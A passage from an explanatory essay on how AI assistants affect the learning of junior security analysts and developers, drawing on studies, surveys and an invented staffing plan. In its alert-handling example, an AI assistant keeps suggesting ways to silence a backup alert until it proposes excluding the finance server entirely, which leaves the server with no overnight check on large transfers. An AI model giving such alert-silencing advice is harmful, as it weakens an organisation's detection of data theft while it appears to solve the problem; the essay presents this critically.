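1. look up the outside address in services that list known threats;
2. search the logs for the internal address that had contacted it;
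3. find out which device had that internal address at the time, because devices change addresses;
4. find out whose device it was;
5. decide whether the activity was harmless, and write up the evidence.

These steps used several systems that didn't share information. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and little of it on the decision.

That SOC also trained students. It had 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, each working 10 to 20 hours a week for a year or two, and only two full-time analysts and two managers. The students had written procedures, but they also needed to know things a general course can't teach, such as how the university's systems and users normally behaved and which alerts kept coming back. Like the novice quartermasters in the US Navy, they started with a small part of the real job that other people's work depended on.

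Triage has never been a perfect way to learn, though. In 2015, Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues reported on six months of fieldwork inside a corporate SOC in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, and traced burnout to several vicious cycles in how the organisation managed its analysts. The main cycle has four factors, which Microsoft explains in its guidance on burnout: skills, empowerment (the freedom to make decisions), creativity and growth. Roughly, an analyst with weak skills gets little freedom, so she repeats the same procedures, rarely has to think of a new approach and learns little, which keeps her skills weak. The model also fitted field notes from a university SOC.

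SOCs had no language models then, so AI can't have caused the problem. The study is a good reason not to count every alert that AI handles as a lost chance to learn. An analyst's first twenty alerts about the same harmless event may teach her how the network works, but the next thousand mostly wear her out. Giving those to an AI assistant could help her learn if she gets harder work in exchange rather than just a longer queue.

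### One alert handled in two ways

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a SOC's software reports that a finance server has sent 40 gigabytes of encrypted data to an outside address it has never contacted. The alert comes from a rule that flags transfers of more than 10 gigabytes outside working hours, because thieves often copy files at night. A junior analyst picks up the alert. She has others waiting, and her manager counts how many she closes.

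She could look for the cause. The address belongs to a cloud storage company, but thieves rent storage too, so she can't rule out theft. She searches the server's records and finds that the backup program sent the data. It runs at two every night, but until yesterday it sent the data somewhere else. She messages the colleague who manages backups, who tells her that the company has just changed storage suppliers, a change nobody had reported to the SOC.

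She then writes a more precise detection rule, which ignores a large overnight transfer only if the backup program sends it to the new supplier. A senior analyst reads the rule and asks her what would happen if an intruder used the backup program to steal files. She hadn't thought of that, and adds an alert for any backup more than twice the usual size. The job takes her about two hours.

She could instead paste the alert into an AI assistant and ask how to stop it. The assistant suggests that the limit may be too low, so she raises it from 10 gigabytes to 25 and closes the alert. The next night the backup triggers the alert again. The assistant suggests ignoring the outside address, but the supplier uses many addresses, so there is another alert on the third night. The assistant then suggests leaving the finance server out of the rule. She does, and the alerts stop. She has spent about five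 minutes on the alerts each night.

| | She finds the cause | She tries suggestions until the alert stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | About 2 hours | About 15 minutes |
| Alerts closed | 1 | 3 |
| What the analyst has learned | How to trace a transfer to a program, whom to ask about backups, and how to exclude only the harmless case | Three settings that can silence an alert |
| What the team has | A better rule and a written explanation | No overnight check on large transfers from the finance server |
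| If a thief later copies files from that server with another program | An alert | No alert |

Trying suggestions in this way is reactive work, which starts when something goes wrong and ends when the symptom stops. Analysts worked reactively long before they had AI, for example by silencing noisy rules. But an analyst working alone eventually runs out of things to try and has to think about the cause, while an analyst with an AI assistant can always get another suggestion.

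The manager would have trouble seeing the difference between the two approaches. If it takes ten minutes to dismiss the backup alert each night, either one saves the team about 60 hours a year. The analyst who tried suggestions would even look better on the count of closed alerts, by three to one. SOCs do rely on such counts. Christopher Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that the number of incidents handled was the most common SOC measure for the tenth year running, used by 70 per cent of respondents. Only about 150 people completed the part of the survey that covered measures, and the number of incidents handled describes a whole SOC, not one analyst. Still, a team that has to justify its budget by the number of incidents it handles has little reason to reward an analyst for spending two hours on one false alarm.

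Using the assistant didn't have to make things worse. If the analyst had asked it why a finance server might send a lot of data at night, it would probably have mentioned backups immediately. An AI agent that could search the logs might have found the backup program and written an equally good rule, which would have kept the team's protection in place. But the analyst would have learned only from reading the agent's work, and she might not have known enough to ask the senior analyst's question about an intruder.

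### Developers who leave security until review

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues presented *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) at SOUPS, a conference on how people use security and privacy tools. They watched 15 professional software engineers, none of them security staff, encounter security problems while using AI. The engineers had between one and five years' experience.

Each session lasted 45 to 60 minutes and began with an interview about security and AI. Fourteen of the 15 participants then coded with an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most chose one of three tasks, which were to set up a new project, build the part of a web service that lets users update their profiles, or repair a program that mixed up people's files when they uploaded them at the same time. All three tasks raised security questions that the instructions didn't mention.

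Bappy and colleagues concluded that developers who use AI think about security more when reviewing code than when writing it. In the profile task, for example, a developer who writes the code by hand has to decide how the program identifies the user requesting a change, and may well wonder whether one user could edit another's profile. A developer who asks for the finished code gets working code in which the assistant has already made that decision, and nothing draws her attention to the flaw unless she looks for it. Review also comes late, when the feature seems finished and she is short of time.

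None of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, according to most of the paper, although one passage gives the number as 12. They had just discussed security in the interview, and some had described the relevant kinds of flaw, so the omission wasn't simply due to ignorance.

Only two developers caught security problems that the instructions hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the assistant's code for updating profiles accepted any user ID it received, so anyone could change another user's profile. The other fixed his program and then took a few seconds to ask the assistant whether any security concerns remained, which no other developer did. The reply described a problem he hadn't considered, that an attacker could overwhelm the program with requests.

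The researchers had expected developers who learned to program before AI assistants to handle security differently from those who had always had them. They found no reliable difference, but the study was too small to detect one. Of the 14 developers who coded, two succeeded, and neither was among the four who had started work since 2024. That would happen about half the time even if experience made no difference, so the results are compatible with a large advantage for experience as well as with none. Nobody had more than five years' experience, so the study can't show how a developer with 15 years would have done.

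The study also had no group working without AI. Developers often overlooked security before they had assistants, so these 14 might have done so without AI. One said he would not be satisfied with the same code in his real job. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues that did include a comparison group. In it, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But that experiment used an older assistant, and current ones may write safer code by default.

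The evidence on pressure comes from interviews with the developers. One said that with AI tools "security considerations take a backseat in my head". Another said that executives push AI without understanding its weaknesses, and that people then accept code without reading it. Nobody varied the deadline to test whether it affected how carefully people checked. If the developers are right, companies are shifting security work to review just as review is becoming less thorough, as happened at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

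### What SOC analysts ask an assistant

SOC analysts' work requires them to be suspicious, so they may use AI more carefully than developers do. Logs from eSentire give some support for this. Singh, Tariq and colleagues read 3,090 questions that 45 of the company's analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts volunteered for the trial and could use GPT-4 for work however they liked, as long as they didn't give it confidential data.

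| What analysts wanted | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Help understanding or writing computer commands | 31% |
| Help writing or improving text, such as incident reports | 22% |
| Help with code, scripts or search patterns | 11% |
| A verdict, such as whether something was malicious | About 4% |

The first three rows describe the task and the last describes the kind of answer, so a question can count in more than one row. Typically, an analyst gave the assistant a command that had run on a customer's computer, asked what it did, and then decided what it meant for the investigation. Singh, Tariq and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts want evidence and prefer to make decisions themselves. By that reading, most of these exchanges were closer to engaged use than to delegation.

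There are more ordinary explanations too. This version of GPT-4 couldn't search the company's systems or the internet, and the rules kept confidential details out of the questions, so it wasn't much use for deciding whether an alert on a customer's network mattered. The volunteers may also have been more careful because they knew their questions were being recorded. And asking for an explanation doesn't prove that an analyst learned from it, because the analyst could keep asking what the same type of command does.

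The logs might settle that last point, because each analyst who was learning should gradually stop asking about commands they had already met. The published analysis doesn't track this, and it can't compare juniors with seniors because the researchers removed the link between questions and seniority to protect people's identities. One analyst sent about 600 of the questions. eSentire part-funded the work with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which plans a follow-up using two years of data and information about analysts' own experiences.

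Newer assistants do much more of the job. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, an agent reads an alert, makes the lookups in the first four steps of triage and drafts the report. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them. During the last four months of the study, analysts used its work in their final report in more than 90 per cent of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of the time they spent on alerts, though the estimate relies on their memory of how long the work took by hand.

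Analysts didn't necessarily accept whatever the agent wrote. It presented its evidence as they would have, later with screenshots, so that they could check it quickly. They could also rewrite its instructions, and several gave it their own way of investigating. But an analyst needs to have a method before she can teach it. The researchers offered the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers judged experienced enough, so the results don't show how it would affect a student in her first month.

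The agent takes over the copying and waiting, but juniors may learn something from doing the lookups, such as which logs exist and what normal activity looks like. A student who reads only the agent's finished report sees which device made a connection but not how to find that out. The study did not test whether this matters, which depends on how often the agent is wrong or unavailable.

### Analysts who stop checking

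Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, asked 25 people at 17 organisations about language models in security operations centres. Only seven were analysts. The others were engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. They rated five risks and were most worried about over-reliance, or trusting the model so much that nobody notices its mistakes. They feared missing a real attack more than wasting time on false alarms.

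They named time pressure as one cause, along with fatigue, inexperience and habit. A few admitted that they didn't always check the model's answers themselves. One manager, describing what he or she expected rather than a particular event, said this might happen without any pressure. People find that the tool works in their private lives, then in the SOC, and at some point they skip a check because it's easier, and "then they skip it again and again."

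Several people felt pressure from outside the SOC to adopt AI. They said competitors were investing heavily and attackers had language models too. One engineer called the pressure immense and said there was no turning back. This pressure is different from a usage target, but it could have the same effect if managers respond by giving analysts more alerts.

The participants disagreed about whom AI helps. Some thought language models were most useful for juniors, while others argued that only experts can reliably tell when a model is wrong. In a study by Kramer and colleagues, which Banstola and colleagues describe, 18 analysts worked with AI summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while those that people and AI wrote together could save effort and read better. Both groups of participants could be right, since a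 junior would gain the most from a good summary but be the least likely to notice a missing detail.

AI is also changing where juniors get their answers, as it has for software developers. An engineer at one very large organisation was pleased with a tool that lets juniors ask questions about the SOC's systems, because seniors then have "more time to take care of more important things", implying that answering juniors is less important. At another company, the head of security said that an assistant had made it much faster to train new staff in an office with high turnover. Seniors in such an office may have little time to teach each junior, so an assistant could well be better than what the juniors had before.

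One analyst feared that a security operations center (SOC) would end up with a generation of staff who could no longer work without AI, and compared this to people losing the ability to read a paper map. Thurner and colleagues marked this statement as based on expectation rather than experience, and nobody in the study provided evidence that it had happened.

### Surveys and forecasts

Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is the best guide to how common AI is in SOCs. Of the 444 people in security operations who responded, 79 per cent use AI or machine-learning tools, 36 per cent as part of a defined way of working and 43 per cent without one. So more than half of those who use AI have no agreed procedure for when to use it or how to check it.

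Crowley warns that analysts may accept confident, well-written answers that they lack the skill to challenge. The worry is reasonable, but the survey counted users and did not measure mistakes. SANS sells the training that would address the problem. Horizon3.ai, a security company, sponsored the survey, as did Dataminr, according to its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026). Companies that sell security tools have an interest in showing that SOCs need help.

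The survey gives indirect support to the older research on burnout. When asked what keeps SOC staff in their jobs, 26 per cent of respondents chose meaningful work, 24 per cent career progression, 16 per cent training and 14 per cent money. Analysts should therefore be more likely to stay if AI does only the dull part of triage, but they may be less likely to stay if it also does the investigations and leaves them to approve its reports. Managers may not notice the effect on retention in time, as only 32 per cent of respondents thought management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 59 per cent of 69 senior executives in a separate survey.

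A smaller survey suggests that machine learning has improved some people's jobs. Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, questioned 58 security professionals, mostly with more than five years' experience. They found that 84 per cent said AI had reduced irrelevant alerts, and several described spending less time on routine alerts and more on looking for threats. But 57 per cent had received no formal training in AI. Boughton and Reid studied software that filters and ranks alerts, not language models, and recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn. Software that removes false alarms before anybody sees them leaves the remaining investigations to the analyst, unlike an assistant that explains an alert or writes the report.

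Employers may also be cutting the people who could teach. In an article published by ISC2 (2026), a professional association that certifies security staff, a practitioner argues that layoffs and hiring freezes are most dangerous when they remove senior staff. The practitioner says software can find patterns, but experienced people are needed to tell a break-in from a badly configured system. This is one person's opinion, and the same layoffs could have happened without AI.

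The most quoted numbers about the future come from Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to businesses. All three of these are forecasts:

| Forecast | By | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| A third of senior SOC roles will be vacant | 2028 | Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* |
| 75 per cent of SOC teams will lose some of their basic analysis skills | 2030 | Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* |
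| Half of enterprises will face irreversible skill shortages in at least two critical roles | 2030 | Gartner's *AI’s Double-Edged Sword* |

Gartner expects business leaders to push for more automation to save money, and juniors to learn mainly from AI tools instead of from mentors and practice. It also expects security operations centers to need fewer juniors while depending more on seniors, which can't last unless somebody trains the next seniors.

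The logic is plausible, but the figures add no support for it because they are predictions, not observations. The forecast about basic skills will also be hard to check, because most SOCs would need to know how skilled their analysts are now before anyone could say in 2030 that 75 per cent of teams had become less skilled.

### A test that SOCs could run

No study reviewed here measured analysts' competence before and after their SOC adopted AI. The closest is *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), an experiment that compared how well people spotted phishing emails and network intrusions with and without a language model. But its participants were not experts, and an experiment can't show what happens to professionals over months of ordinary work. Thurner and colleagues want researchers to compare junior and senior analysts as they triage alerts under time pressure, with and without AI. This would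 show how pressure affects their checking. Researchers would also have to test the same analysts later without AI to show whether it had changed their competence.

SOCs are unusually well placed to do this because they keep old alerts and often know how each one turned out. Suppose 20 analysts each judge 40 old alerts without AI, and 10 of the 40 were real attacks, giving the group 200 chances to catch an attack. If they catch 160 before the SOC adopts AI and 140 in a similar test a year later, chance alone would produce a change that large only about 2 per cent of the time. The real uncertainty would be somewhat greater because some analysts and alerts are harder to assess than others. The SOC would also need a comparison team that hadn't adopted AI, or its result would be open to the same doubts as the Polish colonoscopy study.

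At least one employer already has part of such a test. The company with the training assistant also uses it to certify analysts' skills. The assistant keeps writing new questions, so people can't pass by memorising old ones. Thurner and colleagues don't report results, and answering questions about alerts may be easier than investigating the alerts.

Most SOCs can no longer take a true baseline measurement from before they adopted AI, since 79 per cent of Crowley's respondents already use it. They could still compare new recruits by giving half of them an AI assistant on their first day and the other half one after six months of triage by hand. At the end of the year, all the recruits would investigate the same old alerts without the assistant.

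## What managers can do, and how well it has been tested

A SOC manager who ran that comparison might find that recruits who had AI from their first day were worse at investigating without it, and would then have to change something. Most managers will have no such test when they decide what to reward, which work people should do without AI, how to set up the assistant for learners, how to pay for mentoring and how to check what people can do. Researchers have tested some of the options, mostly in schools and universities.

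### Rewarding results instead of use

Employers lose almost nothing when they stop counting how often staff use AI. When the medical-device company halved its query target, most of the queries that disappeared were pointless. An employer who still wants reluctant staff to try the tool can require it for real work for three weeks and then let people choose, as the education company did.

Choosing what to reward instead is harder. The two repairs to the March sales report look the same in a count of finished tasks, but later results might show the difference. The developer's manager could track how often the same kind of fault returns within three months, and a SOC manager could count the recurring alerts that stopped because somebody dealt with the cause. These measures take months to collect and depend partly on luck, and it is often unclear who deserves the credit.

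Managers could reward good habits directly, for example with a target for review comments, but people could easily game it with short or pointless ones. For this reason, a large American online retailer described in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2025) expects its software engineers to comment on one another's code but doesn't reward extensive comments. Holmstrom and Milgrom's alternative was to weaken the rewards for competing work. A company could, for instance, leave counts of closed tasks out of the reviews of first-year staff. Nobody seems to have tested whether juniors then learn more.

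### What pilots do by hand

Airlines have faced a similar problem for decades. Pilots usually control the aircraft by hand only during take-off and landing, yet they must be able to take over at any moment. In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported weaknesses in how crews managed automated systems. *Flightpath Management* (2022) contains the FAA's current advice to airlines, much of which would suit an office.

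| FAA's advice to airlines | A version for an office |
|---|---|
| Encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in the simulator, for example when workload is low | Do some real tasks without AI in quiet periods, as well as exercises |
| Let the captain decide each time, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience | Let the person doing the work decide, considering the deadline and the cost of a mistake |
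| Avoid blanket rules, and avoid quotas of hours unless scientific evidence supports them | Don't ban AI every Friday whatever the workload |
| Practise with different parts of the automation switched off | Let the assistant explain but not edit, or review but not write |
| Make sure pilots on flights with extra crew also get practice | Make sure people who mostly approve other people's work also get practice |

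The FAA, which has long experience of this problem, also warns airlines that requiring pilots to use automation too much may weaken their manual skills. Targets for AI use raise a similar worry. The agency bases its advice on studies of accidents and incidents, which identified the loss of manual skill as a danger. It doesn't cite a trial comparing airlines that encourage manual flying with airlines that don't, and it gives no figure for how much practice is enough.

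Practice also disrupts work less at an airline than at most employers. A flight lands at about the same time when a pilot flies it by hand, and a second pilot is watching, whereas the developer who traced the date fault by hand took most of a day. Employers therefore have to choose which tasks people should still do by hand. Good candidates are the first few tasks of each kind that a junior encounters, and tasks where someone will later have to judge the assistant's work. Employers can drop practice in skills like the butchers' knife-sharpening.

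Pilots practise to keep skills they already have, but a junior who has never investigated an alert needs more than an occasional hour of practice, and needs someone to explain what went wrong.

### Setting up the assistant for learners

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of a restricted assistant, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish secondary school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without help.

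The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some had only their books and notes, some had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and the rest had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with a correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem. The table shows average scores, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

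| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The chatbot raised practice scores by about half but cut exam scores by 17 per cent, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The tutor prevented this loss, but although pupils did more than twice as well in practice with it, they learned no more than pupils with a textbook. If a manager switches to such a tool, better work may therefore not mean more learning. Pupils with the chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated their exam performance.

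The most common message pupils sent the chatbot was "What is the answer?", and GPT-4 answered it correctly only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether its mistakes had misled pupils and concluded that the main problem was that pupils had relied on it to solve problems for them. If so, today's more accurate models would not remove the harm.

Unlike the chatbot, the tutor held back answers and had the teachers' solutions, so the trial can't show how much each difference contributed. This matters at work because a manager can't write out the solution to a fault that nobody has traced. A SOC could write out solutions to old alerts, which would make those alerts good training material.

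A much larger trial did find that people learned more. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes on applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help, and randomly chose which classes would start at once or wait a term. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-play with simulated clients. Most tools required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

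Students in the classes that started at once scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams without AI than past results predicted. Averaging by class instead gives 0.26, with a range of 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be large or negligible. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the freedom they gave instructors. But the waiting classes had none of the new tools, so the trial can't show whether a good centrally designed tool would have done as well. It was also too small to show which designs worked.

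In interviews, six of the 25 instructors who used the tools noticed changes in how students used human help, and one said that fewer students came to office hours. Four used the logs of students' questions to see where students were getting stuck. With a junior's agreement, a senior engineer could read the junior's logs in the same way and learn some of what the junior no longer asks colleagues. But juniors may ask fewer simple questions if they know a senior will read them.

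AI companies now offer ready-made restricted modes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a learning mode in Claude Code that leaves small but important pieces of the program for the developer to write. Since July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT has had a study mode that asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised test of study mode on more than 300 college students. Those with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics than those using ordinary web searches and videos, but showed no clear gain in neuroscience. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it didn't compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, although most employers would be choosing between those two.

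There is much less evidence from workplaces. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested a tutor inside the code editor on 15 professional developers at one organisation. They wrote better prompts after an hour with it, but the test covered only prompts and didn't measure whether the improvement lasted. Nobody seems to have tested Claude Code's learning mode on working developers.

A manager can switch on a learning mode in minutes, but people then finish more slowly because they have to write or reason out part of the answer. Three of the instructors in the university trial saw students use the tools to get tasks done, and one of them described heavier use as assignment deadlines approached. A developer with a repair due that afternoon will probably switch the learning mode off, so a manager who wants people to use it has to allow for the extra time.

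### Paying for mentoring

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais measured what engineers give up when they mentor. Before the pandemic, some of the retailer's engineering teams sat together in one building, while others had members elsewhere. When the offices closed in 2020, only the first group lost the benefit of sitting together, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences, as Gong and colleagues did with the query target.

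Sitting near teammates increased the comments that engineers received on their code by about 18 per cent, and most of the extra comments were useful. Young engineers and new staff gained the most. Working in buildings a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working several states apart.

Senior engineers produced less because of this. While the offices were open, seniors whose teams shared one building wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than seniors on split teams. The gap returned when the company called people back to the office three days a week. Engineers on teams that could sit together then wrote about 12 per cent fewer programs than those on scattered teams, and experienced staff accounted for the whole difference. When Emanuel and colleagues presented their work at the company, one senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at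 home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

While the offices were closed, engineers who had previously sat with their whole team were three percentage points less likely to introduce a fault so bad that colleagues had to undo the change than engineers from split teams, who took years to catch up. This is unusually good evidence that feedback at work affects what people can do later. The retailer began recording code quality only after the offices had closed, so there is no earlier baseline for this comparison, but quality improved again when teams came back together, especially among new staff. The study doesn't test what happens when a junior can get feedback from an AI assistant.

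If mentoring costs seniors about a tenth of their output, an employer who wants it should lower their targets by about a tenth.

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Microsoft executives Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman propose making such teaching a formal job. They argue that AI agents speed up senior engineers, who know how to direct and check them, but slow down beginners, who don't. Companies then have a reason to hire seniors and automate juniors' work, which would leave the profession without future seniors. They want companies to keep hiring beginners and pair them with experienced engineers.

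The model comes from nursing, where a preceptor is an experienced nurse who works beside a new one. According to LeadDev, which interviewed Hanselman, the pairing would usually last a year or longer, and the two would work as equals so that the newcomer felt free to ask anything. Beginners would have to show that they were ready before earning the title of engineer, just as nurses must before they practise.

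InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) calls the article a peer-reviewed opinion piece, and the preceptor scheme has no published results from software teams. Giving one beginner five hours a week would take about six weeks of a senior's time over a year. The scheme has a good chance of working because it pays somebody to do what Lave and Wenger saw in workshops where people learned well. But preceptors could also end up with the title and no time to teach, which is a risk for any mentoring scheme in a company that still measures seniors by their output.

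AI could reduce the effort of mentoring by helping mentors instead of replacing them. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites research on Tutor CoPilot, a system that suggests replies for human tutors to use. Tutors who had its suggestions asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in five British secondary schools where human tutors approved the vast majority of an AI tutor's draft messages without editing them, and seemed comfortable with a higher workload. But a senior engineer who only approves drafts may learn little about the junior.

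### Checking what people can do

The easiest check is to ask people to explain their work, as the Summer of Code mentors did. Some people can't even remember it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students who had used AI scored 89 per cent on the coding task, compared with 69 per cent for those who hadn't. But 41 per cent of the AI users couldn't recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

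A reviewer should ask what the code is for and what would happen if part of it changed, because a developer can recall a line without understanding it. Balepur and colleagues used a language model to write such questions about each student's own website, from templates that a professional engineer had checked. A reviewer could generate two questions about each change in the same way and spend a few minutes on the answers.

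Drills without AI can show whether someone could have done the work alone, which questions about finished work don't. The FAA points out that pilots know the standard exercises in advance and repeat them often, so good results may not reflect their real skill. It recommends adding unexpected situations. An office team can do the same by using old incidents that the person being tested hasn't seen, and changing them each time. Drills take a few hours a month, and someone has to prepare them. Nobody seems to have tested whether regular drills preserve skill in an office.

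Reviews after real incidents can show gaps that nobody thought to test. After fixing the problem, the team can ask who approved the faulty change, whether that person could have explained it, and whether the deadline stopped anyone from checking. Aviation's advice on manual flying came from studying failures in this way, and airlines also use pilots' voluntary reports. People will answer honestly only if their answers don't count against them. Serious incidents are rare, so a team that relies on them alone may discover gaps too late.

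### A team of six

In this invented example, a security operations center has two senior analysts and four juniors, who each work 40 hours a week. With an AI assistant, an alert takes 10 minutes, and the juniors clear 816 a week. By hand, an alert takes 30 minutes. The manager currently judges the juniors by how many alerts they close.

| Hours a week | Four juniors, before | Four juniors, after | Two seniors, before | Two seniors, after |
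|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts with the assistant | 136 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| Alerts by hand | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing the causes of repeated alerts | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One-to-one teaching | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Drills and incident reviews | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Checking alerts that the assistant closed alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Investigations and projects | 0 | 0 | 68 | 58 |
| Meetings and handovers | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

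**Rewards.** The manager stops ranking juniors by how many alerts they close and instead tracks how many recurring alerts the team has eliminated and how many real attacks it has missed.

Each junior practices by handling about six alerts a week by hand, choosing quiet moments and unfamiliar kinds of alert. The three hours this takes are an allowance, not a quota, because nobody knows the right amount of practice and the FAA's warning about untested quotas applies here too.

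When juniors trace the cause of a repeated alert, they use the AI assistant in a mode where it asks questions and points to the relevant logs but doesn't suggest settings.

Each senior mentors two juniors, meeting each for an hour a week. The manager cuts the seniors' project targets to match the ten hours that their new duties take.

**Checks.** In the weekly hour, the junior explains one closed alert. The whole team does a two-hour drill on an old incident every four weeks and a one-hour incident review every two weeks. The seniors together spend another two hours a week preparing. A few drills with four juniors can show who needs help with what, but can't reliably show whether the group is improving.

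The juniors now clear 696 alerts a week instead of 816. To cover the other 120, the manager lets the assistant close the most repetitive kinds of alert by itself, and a senior checks one in ten of those. That risks missing an attack that looks like a routine false alarm, so the manager should choose those kinds carefully.

The shortfall should shrink as the juniors fix noisy rules. If each week they find the cause of one false alarm that goes off every night and write a better rule, the team will have seven fewer alerts to handle every week from then on. After about 18 weeks, that makes up for all 120 alerts. This assumes that the SOC has that many noisy rules to fix and that new ones appear more slowly than the juniors fix them. A badly run SOC is more likely to meet the first condition than the second.

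### When rivals skip all this

The plan takes about an eighth of the team's time. An employer could reasonably object that a rival with a comparable team and the same assistant will use that time to clear more alerts and finish more projects, and may win the customers.

The employer is right for the first few months, because the rival is in the grace period that Repenning and Sterman described. Whether the rival stays ahead depends on how much of the work still needs human competence.

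According to *Vibe Coding*, Amazon has two people review changes to about 335 critical systems as part of a 90-day programme to make its code safer. Other companies could likewise concentrate practice and careful review where a mistake would do the most harm, without slowing down all their work.

The retailer's records strengthen the objection, because they show the poaching that Becker's argument predicts. While its offices were closed, 1.2 per cent of the engineers who had sat with their teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9 per cent of the others. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of those who had sat with their teams had left, compared with a sixth of the others.

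Even so, the retailer kept most of the people it had trained, and those who stayed wrote better code. It might have kept more of them by paying them in line with their increased value. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant difference in pay between the two groups, partly because the company gave raises mainly for outperforming teammates, so when a whole team improved together, its members gained nothing.

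Airlines have less reason to worry about rivals who skip training. US regulations require every airline to train its pilots in specific manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall, so none can save money by leaving them out. The advice to fly by hand on ordinary flights is voluntary. Software companies and SOCs have no such common rule, so each has to judge how much of the cost of training juniors it can recover before they leave.
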